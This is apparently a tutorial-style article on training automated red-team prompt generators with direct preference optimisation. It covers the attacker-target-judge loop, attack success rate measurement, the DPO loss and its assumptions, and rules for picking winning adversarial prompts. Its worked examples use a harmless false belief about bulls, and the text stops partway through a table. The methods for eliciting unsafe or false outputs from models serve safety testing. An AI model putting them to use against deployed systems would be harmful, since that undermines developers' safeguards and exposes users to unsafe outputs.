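# Direct preference optimisation for training red-team prompt generators, and how it fails

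## What is a red-team generator, and why train one on pairs of prompts?

A red-team generator is a language model that writes prompts that make another language model fail. Developers build them to find a model's faults before its users do. These faults include false statements, insults, leaked private data, and help that the model should have refused to give. One way to train a generator is on pairs of prompts written for the same purpose, with the more effective prompt in each pair marked. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for learning from such pairs.

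The term "red team" comes from the military. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to American Cold War simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which red-teaming means testing an AI system methodically to find out what harmful things it can do or produce. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes red-teaming from hacking because the process is controlled and a model's own developers typically run it.

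People did much of the early red-teaming. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with a public dataset of 38,961 attacks on the company's models. But hand-written attacks are expensive, and people overlook things. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead used a language model to write questions for a DeepMind chatbot. They listed the hundred noun phrases most often associated with offensive replies. Thirty-seven did not appear in an existing dataset of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot.

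### Probabilities of texts

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. For example, after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", "blue" should get a high probability and "refrigerator" a very low one (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *N-gram Language Models*). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. The product soon becomes tiny, so programs add logarithms instead, which is why formulas for training language models often use log probabilities.

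The model usually writes by drawing each word at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a correct answer one time and a false one the next, which matters a good deal when counting failures.

Perplexity uses the same probabilities to measure how unlikely a text is under a model. It is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to each word. If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and gibberish has high perplexity. Some automated methods search for strings of characters that make a model fail, whether or not they read as language, which makes the results easy for developers to detect. A generator that starts as a language model tends to write prompts that a person might type.

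### One turn of the loop

Automated red teaming runs as a loop with three parts. The attacker is a model that takes a seed, which is a goal or a starting request, and writes a prompt from it. The target, which is the model under test, responds to the prompt. The judge, which may be another model or a simple rule, decides whether the response counts as a failure. The verdict goes into a record of the target's faults and can also be used to train the attacker.

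The false belief that red enrages bulls is a convenient test because a successful attack harms nobody. Bulls cannot properly distinguish red, and they charge at movement. The question of why matadors wave red capes comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) describes as 817 questions built around false beliefs that people hold. Asking the question directly may not get a model to repeat the false belief. In a reply printed in *REAL* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct explanation and mentioned that bulls are colour-blind.

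Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained an attacker to do better. Their seed was the question and a wrong answer, that the colour red angers bulls. The attacker's prompt was a question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and their tactics. It mentioned neither red nor anger. The target, a small Llama model, replied with a description of bullfighting in which the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to attack.

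The part of the reply that Li and colleagues print is not clearly a failure, because it credits the colour with an effect it does not have but does not say that red makes bulls angry. Their judge had to answer whether the response supported the question and its wrong answer taken together, and it returned a probability of "yes" rather than a yes-or-no verdict. The judge was the same Llama model as the target. This is less circular than it sounds, because the judge only had to compare a response with a claim, not know the truth about bulls, but a model that is itself prone to repeating the claim may still judge too leniently. A graded judge has a large advantage for training because it can rank two prompts even when neither has quite worked.

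### Three ways to train the attacker

Perez and colleagues began without training a generator. They gave a language model the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue, half a million times. A trained classifier judged 3.7 per cent of the chatbot's replies offensive. Although that rate was low, it produced 18,444 failures, which gave them data to train on.

The simplest way to use the collected prompts is supervised imitation. The attacker trains on the prompts that worked, so that it becomes more likely to write others like them. This method needs only successful prompts, so it discards the failed ones and any information they hold about what to avoid. Li and colleagues built a dataset of successes without attacking anything. They fed ordinary prompts to the target, recorded its responses, and trained the attacker to predict each prompt from its response. Every example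 was a success by construction, because the prompt had produced the response paired with it. The attacker learned to write prompts on the right subject, but they often failed to produce the intended response.

Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. The attacker writes a prompt, the judge scores the result, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely and low-scoring ones less so. This requires a numerical score for every prompt, and the size of the score has to be meaningful because it affects how much each example changes the attacker. Perez and colleagues derived their scores from the classifier's probability that a reply was offensive, and set a fixed low score for any output without a question mark. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) gave the lowest score to an output too malformed to contain a prompt,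 a slightly higher score to a proper prompt that failed, and a high score to one that succeeded.

An attacker that chases a score can end up writing the same prompt over and over. To hold it back, Perez and colleagues charged it for moving away from its starting point, and measured the distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence). For any text, take the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of that quantity over texts drawn from the trained model:

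KL(trained ‖ start) = Σ p_trained(x) · log [ p_trained(x) / p_start(x) ]

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the starting model splits its output evenly between two questions and the trained one splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the divergence depends on which model comes first, unlike an ordinary distance.

At the weakest penalty that Perez and colleagues report, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40 per cent of the time, more than ten times its rate before training. But 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With the strongest penalty, the attacker's questions were about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human adversaries.

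Training on preference pairs requires less from the judge than reinforcement learning does. The attacker writes several prompts for the same seed, and the judge only has to pick the better of two. Li and colleagues compared prompts using the target's own probabilities. The winner was the prompt after which the target gave the desired response a higher probability. DPO then trains the attacker to favour winners over losers, using a formula that compares the attacker with a frozen copy of an earlier version of itself. A failed prompt is still useful as the loser of a pair, and it can even be the winner if the other prompt did worse.

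To illustrate the differences, suppose the attacker writes four prompts about the bull. The judge estimates the probability that each response supports the false belief as 0.70, 0.30, 0.04 and 0.01, and anything above 0.5 counts as a success.

| Training route | What it needs | What it takes from the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised imitation | Prompts that worked | The 0.70 prompt alone |
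| Reinforcement learning | A score for each prompt | All four, weighted by score |
| Preference pairs | An order between two prompts | Up to six pairs, three of them between failed prompts |

With a harder seed, there would be no 0.70 prompt, and imitation would have nothing to learn from. The pairs would still show that the 0.30 prompt came closer than the others. This is the main reason to train an attacker on pairs, since it most needs help on seeds where there are no successes to copy. The advantage depends on the judge, however, because one that outputs only yes or no would label all three remaining prompts as failures and leave no pair to train on.

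Pairs show which prompt scored higher, but not by how much. A pair scoring 0.04 and 0.01 gets the same label as a pair scoring 0.70 and 0.01, though the difference between two prompts that both score near zero may be noise in the judge. Pairs are convenient, however, because researchers can collect them once and train on them like any fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning usually has to generate and score new prompts throughout the run.

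By 2026 automated red teaming had moved well beyond experiments on a single chatbot, and the largest recent systems use reinforcement learning anyway. Padmakumar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, trained their attacker on more than 36,000 input prompts with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each output against others sampled for the same input. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker, also trained with reinforcement learning, whose attacks are used to train the company's production models.

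### Counting successes

Nearly every claim about an attacker is based on its attack success rate. Lin and colleagues give the classical formula, the number of adversarial queries that succeed divided by the number in the test set. They also note that researchers define success differently. Some search the response for stock refusals such as "I am sorry", and others ask a language model to judge.

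A less visible disagreement concerns the number of tries. Suppose that a single prompt from the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of success on any seed, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt per seed, the attack success rate is 5 per cent. Give each seed 25 attempts, count it as a success if any of them works, and the rate becomes

1 − (1 − 0.05)^25 ≈ 0.72

or 72 per cent. The attacker has not improved and the target has not got worse.

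There is also no fixed conversion between the success rate on one attempt and the rate for at least one success in several, because the relation depends on how the chances of success are spread over the seeds. If five of a hundred seeds succeed every time and the other 95 never do, the rate is 5 per cent whether each seed gets one attempt or 25. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed the effect of this spread in *Comparison requires valid measurement* by making the responses of two Llama 2 chat models more random. The success rate on one attempt stayed near 20 per cent until the randomness became extreme, while the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose, because many prompts had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one.

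This problem has affected published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which a new method scored 89 per cent and an established rival 31. The new method had drawn 392 responses for each goal and selected the most promising, while the rival had drawn one. With 392 tries, a 1 per cent chance per try gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. The new method may still be better, but we cannot tell from these scores.

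Li and colleagues state openly that their rule allows 25 prompts per seed. Under this rule, their full method got the target to support false beliefs 85 per cent of the time. Pooling the prompts from three rounds of training, 75 per seed, raised the figure to 93 per cent. They credit differences in strategy between the rounds, which is plausible, but the extra tries alone would probably have produced some of the gain. OpenAI has used both conventions for the same system. Wallace and colleagues define the rate by whether at least one attack succeeds, while the public announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), tracks successive models by the average over all attempts.

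The judge's mistakes enter the rate as well. If the target truly fails on a share α of single attempts, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

(share of real failures it catches) × α + (share of sound responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two targets both fail half the time, and a judge classifies about 80 per cent of each target's responses correctly. The judge overcounts failures for one target and undercounts them for the other, giving reported rates of 60 and 46 per cent, so the second target looks safer although the two are equally safe. Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound responses, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one "success" in 25 attempts on about 40 per cent of seeds, even against a target that never fails.

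## How does the DPO loss work?

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to label preference pairs as well as to count successes. DPO turns those labels into a loss, the number that training reduces. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the usual way to train a language model on people's preferences. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores each output, to people's choices between pairs of outputs. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, using those scores as the reward. DPO replaces both stages with a single round of training on the pairs.

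Rafailov and colleagues had answers to users' requests in mind, but the algebra is the same whatever the outputs are for. For an attacker, let x be the seed, y a prompt the attacker might write from it, and p(y|x) the probability of y given x. All logarithms are natural.

### The best model under a penalty

The second stage of RLHF looks for the model p that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

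Here r(x, y) is the reward for writing prompt y, and the average is over prompts that the attacker itself writes. The reference model p_ref is a frozen copy of the attacker from before this training. The second term is the kind of penalty that Perez and colleagues used to keep their attacker close to its original model, and the positive number β sets how strong the penalty is.

Most training objectives offer no shortcut to the answer, but this one has an exact solution:

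p_opt(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In the best model, each prompt's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

To see why this is the best, write the reward as β · log exp(r/β) and combine it with the logarithm inside the KL divergence. The objective for one seed becomes

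β · log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p_opt)

The first term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models agree, so the maximum is at p = p_opt.

Suppose the reference model writes only two questions about the bull, a plain one 80 per cent of the time and a more effective one 20 per cent of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.8 and 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54. Dividing by their sum gives 0.60 and 0.40, so the best model still writes the plain question more often. The effective question's share rises to 65 per cent at β = 0.5 and to more than 99.9 per cent at β = 0.1.

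Z(x) is easy to calculate when there are only two possible prompts. A real attacker with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could write about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, which is far too many to sum over. So RLHF has to approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, even though the formula for it is known.

### From rewards to choices

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

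r(x, y) = β · log [ p_opt(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

So anyone with the best model could recover the reward from it, except for a term that depends only on the seed. The logarithm in the middle is the prompt's log-ratio.

The pairs contain choices and not rewards, so the derivation also needs a rule that connects the two. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two prompts in a pair have rewards r_w and r_l, the probability that the judge picks w is

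exp(r_w) / [ exp(r_w) + exp(r_l) ] = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters. Adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing.

Both prompts come from the same seed, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum that nobody can calculate. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels this term. Prompts from different seeds have different Z terms, which don't cancel, so both prompts in each of the attacker's preference pairs have to come from the same seed.

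The last step puts the model under training, p, in place of the unknown p_opt, and looks for the p that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of their probability:

loss = −log σ( β · { log [ p(y_w|x) / p_ref(y_w|x) ] − log [ p(y_l|x) / p_ref(y_l|x) ] } )

averaged over all pairs, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser. The expression in braces is the margin. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, RLHF fits its reward model with the same loss, except that the reward model's two scores stand where DPO has β times the two log-ratios.

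The program computes the loss for each pair from four numbers: the log probabilities of the winner and the loser under the model being trained and under the reference model. The attacker generates no prompts during this training, and the program doesn't query the target or the judge.

Partway through training, the winner in a pair of questions about the bull might have a log-ratio of +2, which makes the attacker 7.4 times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The loser might have a log-ratio of −3, which makes the attacker about a twentieth as likely to write it as the reference model is. The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the scaled margin is 0.5. The modelled preference, which is the probability the formula assigns to the judge's actual choice, is σ(0.5) = 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474.

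Before training, the attacker and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero, the modelled preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Training has changed the odds between these two questions by a factor of e^5, about 148, but the modelled preference has risen only to 0.622. With β = 0.5, the same change would give a modelled preference of 0.924. When β is small, even large changes in probability have little effect on the modelled preference, so the attacker has to move a long way from the reference model before the loss becomes small.

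### What the gradient does

Training adjusts the attacker's parameters, the numbers inside the network, a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient contains the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. For one pair it is

−β · σ( −β · margin ) · [ ∇ log p(y_w|x) − ∇ log p(y_l|x) ]

where ∇ stands for the rates of change with respect to the parameters. A training step goes against the gradient. The bracket therefore gives the direction of the step, towards a more probable winner and a less probable loser.

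The factor σ(−β · margin) is a weight that sets how much this pair counts. It equals the probability that the formula gives to the wrong choice, so it is large when the attacker has the pair the wrong way round and shrinks as the margin grows. At β = 0.1 it behaves like this:

| Margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −5 | 0.378 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
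| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The weight is necessary. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the winner's log probability and lowered the loser's without it, the model produced degenerate text. A likely reason is that a log probability has no lower limit, so without a weight that fades, training can keep pushing the loser down long after the model has stopped writing it.

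β appears twice in the gradient. As the factor in front, it scales the whole step. Inside the weight, it determines how large the margin must be before the pair stops mattering. For the weight to fall to 0.1, the margin has to reach about 22 at β = 0.1 but only 4.4 at β = 0.5.

A pair counts as correctly ordered when the winner has become more probable relative to the loser than it was under the reference model, even if the loser is still the more probable of the two. If the reference model wrote the loser a thousand times as often as the winner, then after the change in the worked example the attacker would still write the loser about seven times as often, but the weight would have dropped below one half. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) call the share of choices that training has moved in the right direction "contextual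 preference accuracy". They show that it falls short of the best achievable by at most the square root of twice the excess loss, so an average loss 0.02 above the lowest possible allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points. This guarantee is fairly loose and covers only the change relative to the reference model. Wills and colleagues point out that both outputs in a pair can lose probability while their ratio improves.

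### What "reward-free" means

Some accounts call DPO reward-free. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference training, uses the term to describe how Z(x) cancels, which lets training proceed without a reward model. The term is accurate in that sense, because developers fit no separate network to score outputs and the loss takes no reward as an input.

But the trained model defines a reward of its own. The quantity

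β · log [ p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ]

takes the reward's place throughout the loss, and the subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". This implicit reward can score any prompt, including one that was in no pair, by comparing its probability under two models. In the worked example the winner's implicit reward is 0.2 and the loser's is −0.3.

In principle, restricting the reward to this form loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function has an equivalent that equals β times the log-ratio of some model and implies the same choices and the same best model. The two rewards differ by an amount that depends only on the seed. The proof requires β to be positive and the reference model to give every output a nonzero probability.

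An implicit reward measures the change in a prompt's probability, so it can be a poor indicator of how often the attacker writes that prompt. If a prompt falls from 30 per cent of the attacker's output to 20 per cent, its implicit reward at β = 0.1 is −0.04. A prompt that rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred million gets +0.23, although the attacker will almost never write it.

Although DPO is called "reward-free", someone or something still has to decide which output won. In one of their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier chose the winners. In red teaming, the choice comes from a judge or, as in Li and colleagues' method, from the target's own probabilities. The scoring happens before training, and the loss uses only the resulting labels. If the judge systematically prefers the wrong kind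 of prompt, the implicit reward will reproduce the error, because the loss has no other information about which prompts are good.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation of the DPO loss from RLHF is exact only if the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the attacker can represent the optimal policy, and the preference pairs cover the outputs that matter.

Bradley-Terry requires more than a consistent ranking. Suppose a judge picks prompt A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time. Each rate corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, and the judge must pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. If it picks A 95 per cent of the time instead, its ranking is still consistent, but its choices don't fit the model. According to Wills and colleagues, Bradley-Terry holds if and only if, for every three outputs A, B and C, the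 log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. When they don't, no single score per output can reproduce the judge's choices, so a larger network cannot remove the error.

The worst violations are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Raheja and Pochhi attribute them to judging different comparisons on different qualities, as when one prompt wins because it is clearer and another because it is more specific. A judge that compares two prompts at a time can produce cycles. Giving each prompt a fixed score, as Li and colleagues' rule for picking winners does, prevents them, but then the same prompt in a pair wins every time. Bradley-Terry assigns a probability of 1 only when the reward gap is infinite.

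The closed-form solution also assumes that the attacker can represent any distribution over prompts, but real networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible texts. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then fits the nearest reward that the network can express, where "nearest" depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

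Coverage concerns prompts outside the pairs. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) define it strictly, requiring that every model that training might produce give each output at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference model. They prove that without this condition DPO guarantees nothing about the objective it was derived from. In their counterexample, the reference model writes only two of three possible outputs. A trained model can have nearly correct implicit rewards for those two and still give each slightly too little probability. The remainder goes to the third output, and the KL divergence becomes infinite because the reference model gives that output zero probability. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the risk is a very large divergence rather than an infinite one.

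Song and colleagues also prove that coverage is enough, provided the implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's outputs. Gopalan and colleagues describe a case in which DPO fails despite full coverage and unlimited data. The results are compatible because the model in that case cannot express an accurate reward, so it does not meet Song and colleagues' condition.

Coverage is especially hard to achieve when training an attacker, because developers want it to find effective prompts that the starting model seldom writes. Pairs sampled from the starting model will contain few such prompts.

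### What β does and does not guarantee

If all the assumptions hold and training reaches the optimum, a reward advantage of one unit multiplies the odds between two prompts by e^(1/β). The best margin depends on both β and the judge's consistency. At β = 0.1, it is log 9 / 0.1, or about 22, if the judge picks the winner 90 per cent of the time, and about 46 if the judge does so 99 per cent of the time. If the judge never varies, there is no finite best margin for any β. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes this overfitting to near-certain preferences as a concern behind identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that limits the margin.

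Even at the optimum, the winner need not be more probable than the loser. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the loser stays ahead when the reference model's preference for it, measured in log-odds, is larger than the reward gap divided by β. This happens with the two questions about the bull at β = 1, where the plain one's initial lead of log 4 = 1.39 exceeds the gap of 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only when the optimal model favours the winner. This seems too strong, because no step of the derivation uses that condition, and by their own account RLHF would also end up favouring the loser. Their calculation is still a useful warning that the objective both methods share can leave a strong bias in the reference model in place when β is large.

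β does not limit how far the attacker actually moves, either. In reinforcement learning, programs usually compute the penalty on outputs that the current model has just written, so the penalty responds when the model drifts. In DPO, β only multiplies the margins of the pairs in the dataset. If training halves the probability of both the winner and the loser, the margin and the loss stay exactly the same, and nothing in the loss depends on where the lost probability went. Raheja and Pochhi put it this way: DPO enforces the KL constraint at the optimal solution and not during training.

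Song and colleagues measured the drift in two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, that they trained to write summaries of at most 53 tokens. After one pass of DPO through the preference data, the KL divergence from the reference model was 44.9 for the smaller model and 69.0 for the larger one. When they added a separate KL penalty, computed on fresh outputs from the model in training, the divergences fell to 27.1 and 49.0. The summaries also improved, and the larger model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44 to 51 per cent. The penalty needs new outputs but no new labels, so an attacker using it would make no extra calls to the target or the judge.

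A small KL divergence can hide extreme changes in rare outputs, because it is an average. Suppose an attacker writes a prompt 1 per cent of the time, and the reference model was e^100 times less likely to write it. The prompt adds only 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the divergence. The pairs will almost certainly contain nothing like it, so its implicit reward is a guess. For this reason, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak when the data cover the outputs poorly. They change one line of DPO to add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so the same prompt would add about 10^41 to it.

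## How are the winning and losing adversarial prompts chosen?

The labels on the pairs are DPO's only information about which prompts are good, so the rule for choosing winners determines what the attacker learns. In a fairly typical early arrangement, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, trained an attacker and a target against each other over three rounds. The attacker's loss is the usual DPO loss for two prompts written from the same seed:

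loss = −log σ( β · margin )

The winning prompt is one that drew an unsafe response from the target, and the losing prompt is one that did not. The reference model is the attacker from the end of the previous round.

This formula doesn't include the target's response, which matters only because it determines which prompt wins. When developers use DPO to train a chatbot, the judge reads the two outputs it compares, but when they train an attacker, the judge usually reads the target's response to each prompt, which might have been different on another try.

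### Chance and error in the labels

Suppose one question about the bull gets the target to repeat the false belief 40 per cent of the time, and a weaker question does so 20 per cent of the time. The target answers each question once, and the judge makes no mistakes. The chance that only the stronger question succeeds is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the chance that only the weaker one does is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. In the other 56 per cent of cases, the two results match and there is no pair. The weaker question is therefore the winner in 0.12 / 0.44, or 27 per cent, of the pairs in the dataset.

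Sampling more responses to each question helps, but only partly. If the target answers each question five times and the question with more failures is chosen as the winner, 18 per cent of the pairs still have the winner and loser reversed.

If the judge also makes mistakes, catching 80 per cent of real failures and wrongly flagging 20 per cent of sound responses, the measured success rates for the two questions become 44 and 32 per cent. With one response per question, the share of wrong pairs rises from 27 to 37 per cent. If the judge is right only 55 per cent of the time, that share reaches 48 per cent, so the labels are little better than random.

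Judges that poor may be common in red teaming. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human ratings of responses to five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The test was hard because the sample contained only responses that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful, and a harmless response that has misled one judge is likely to mislead others.

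But flagged responses determine which prompts win, so errors among them matter most for an attacker's pairs. By the counts in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful. (The paper prints the percentages beside these counts the wrong way round, but it also reports that ratings become rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts.) That share won't carry over directly to other systems, because some of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to flag a harmless response.

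The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour. A similar precaution for an attacker's pairs would be to require several flagged responses before a prompt can win. This works well against independent errors but does little when a judge makes the same mistake on every response of a certain kind.

The target's randomness does have one benefit. Let a and b be the success rates of two prompts. When exactly one of them succeeds, the probability that it is the first is

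a(1 − b) / [ a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) ] = σ( log [ a / (1 − a) ] − log [ b / (1 − b) ] )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each prompt's log-odds of success as its reward. Labels from single responses therefore satisfy one of DPO's assumptions exactly, and the best margin is finite. For the two questions about the bull, the reward gap is 0.98 and the best margin at β = 0.1 is about 10. With an imperfect judge the formula still holds, but a and b become the rates at which the judge flags responses to each prompt, so DPO will favour prompts whose responses the judge tends to flag.

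### What a yes-or-no label discards

Diao and colleagues made each seed by picking a type of risk or a style of attack and joining three example prompts of that type or style. In every round, the attacker wrote five prompts for each of 5,000 seeds, and the target gave five responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, marked each response safe or unsafe. This produced 5,000 × 5 × 5 = 125,000 records, from which they built about 4,800 pairs for the attacker. They also built pairs for the target from these records, with a safe response winning over an unsafe one to the same prompt.

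The 125,000 verdicts yielded fewer than one attacker pair per seed. Much of the loss comes from labelling each prompt only as a success or a failure, because two prompts with the same label can't form a pair. If one unsafe response is enough for a success, a prompt that worked once in five tries can't be paired with one that worked every time.

A seed gives a pair only if at least one of its prompts succeeds and at least one fails. If each of five prompts succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of this is 1 − q^5 − (1 − q)^5:

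| Chance that a prompt succeeds | Seeds that give a pair | Out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 4,690 |
| 5% | 23% | 1,130 |
| 1% | 5% | 245 |

Diao and colleagues had enough winning and losing prompts because their attacker and target improved together, and between 51 and 59 per cent of attacks worked on the target of the same round. Yes-or-no labels would leave the attacker with very little to learn from if the target resisted 99 per cent of prompts, or if nearly every prompt succeeded.

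Counting how many responses to a prompt are unsafe keeps more of the information. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a safety policy as its seed, which describes a class of content that a model should not produce. The attacker wrote thousands of prompts for each policy. The target, or a small open model standing in for it where necessary, gave five responses to each prompt, and the prompt's score was the number of responses that the judge called unsafe. The highest-scoring prompts became the winners, and the losers were drawn at random from the rest.

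A full score of five is hard to get by luck. A prompt that works 40 per cent of the time has a 0.4^5, or about 1 per cent, chance of getting one, compared with 59 per cent for a prompt that works 90 per cent of the time. But among 10,000 prompts that each work 40 per cent of the time, about 100 would still get full scores. Drawing losers at random is also rather crude, because a loser may have scored nearly as well as the winner, or just as well if there are more full scores than places for winners.

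### Ranking by the target's own probabilities

When developers can read the target's probabilities, they can rank prompts without sampling any responses. Li and colleagues choose the desired response in advance, feed the target a prompt followed by that response, and read the probability that the target assigns to the response. Repeating the calculation gives the same probability, so the label doesn't depend on chance. Developers can also use the probability to rank two prompts when neither would produce the desired response in a thousand tries.

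This requires a desired response, and a false belief, such as that red angers bulls, can be stated in many ways. Li and colleagues therefore train two models with DPO. One writes a response that would support the false belief, and the other writes a prompt to elicit that response. They rank the responses by the judge's probability of "yes" and the prompts by the target's probability of producing the response.

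They first tried the more obvious approach of training one model on the judge's verdict. In a test on questions generated from ordinary chat data, each with its own desired answer, this did no better than supervised imitation. The geometric average of the judge's probability for the desired answer was 0.32 in both cases, compared with 0.50 for the two-step method. One possible reason for the first approach's weaker result is that the judge scores a prompt only by the single response the target happens to write, which may give DPO very little information about a prompt that was almost good enough.

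Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, used the target's preference between two responses. Their starting data contained 42,537 prompts, each with a better and a worse response already attached. The attacker rewrote each prompt it was given in eight ways. Each rewrite y got the score

log [ p_def(bad|y) / p_def(good|y) ] − α · log [ p_ref(bad|y) / p_ref(good|y) ]

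where p_def is the target, here called the defender because it was also in training, and p_ref is its original version. The highest and lowest scorers formed the pair. Eight rewrites allow 28 pairs, so this rule ignores most of the possible comparisons in order to keep the one with the widest gap.

The number α sets how much the score is reduced for weaknesses the original model also had. At α = 1, the score is the negative of the margin in the defender's DPO loss, so the attacker is trained towards prompts on which the defender's training has gone most wrong. But the defender begins as a copy of the original model, so at α = 1 every rewrite would score zero at the start, and the choice of winner would be arbitrary.

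Wang and colleagues compared this score with one from a separately trained reward model. After training against the attacker, the defender's responses beat those of its original version on harmlessness 83 per cent of the time when the score came from the defender's own probabilities, and 77 per cent when it came from the reward model. The test had only 60 prompts, so the difference is four prompts. Changing α moved the result between 65 and 83 per cent with no steady trend, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. On a separate set of attacks, which gives somewhat better evidence, ranking by the defender's probabilities produced the more resistant defender for three of four attack types.

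Both methods need the target's probabilities, which developers have for their own models and for open ones but often not for a competitor's. They also depend on particular wordings, so a prompt that leads the target to repeat the false belief in different words from the stored response may get little credit.

### Combining several aims in one score

An attacker that finds only bizarre prompts is of limited use to developers who want to know what ordinary users will encounter. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, therefore ranked prompts by how likely they were as well as by what they elicited. Their targets were models with no chat training, which simply continued a conversation from Reddit. The conversation so far was the seed, the attacker added some text, and the target wrote what came next. The attacker's text y was then scored by

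w₁ · U(response) + w₂ · U(y and response together) + w₃ · (average log probability per token of y)

U is the probability that a later version of Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe". The second term covers cases where the two texts are harmless separately but harmful together. The third term is the negative logarithm of the text's perplexity under the target model, so it rewards text that the target is more likely to generate.

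Different rules can pick different winners from the same two prompts. Suppose the target repeats the false belief in two of five responses to question A and one of five responses to B. A stored wrong answer has probability 10^−20 after A and 10^−12 after B, and a stored right answer has probability 10^−22 after A and 10^−11 after B. Question A is oddly worded, and its average log probability per token is −5, compared with −2 for B.

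| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
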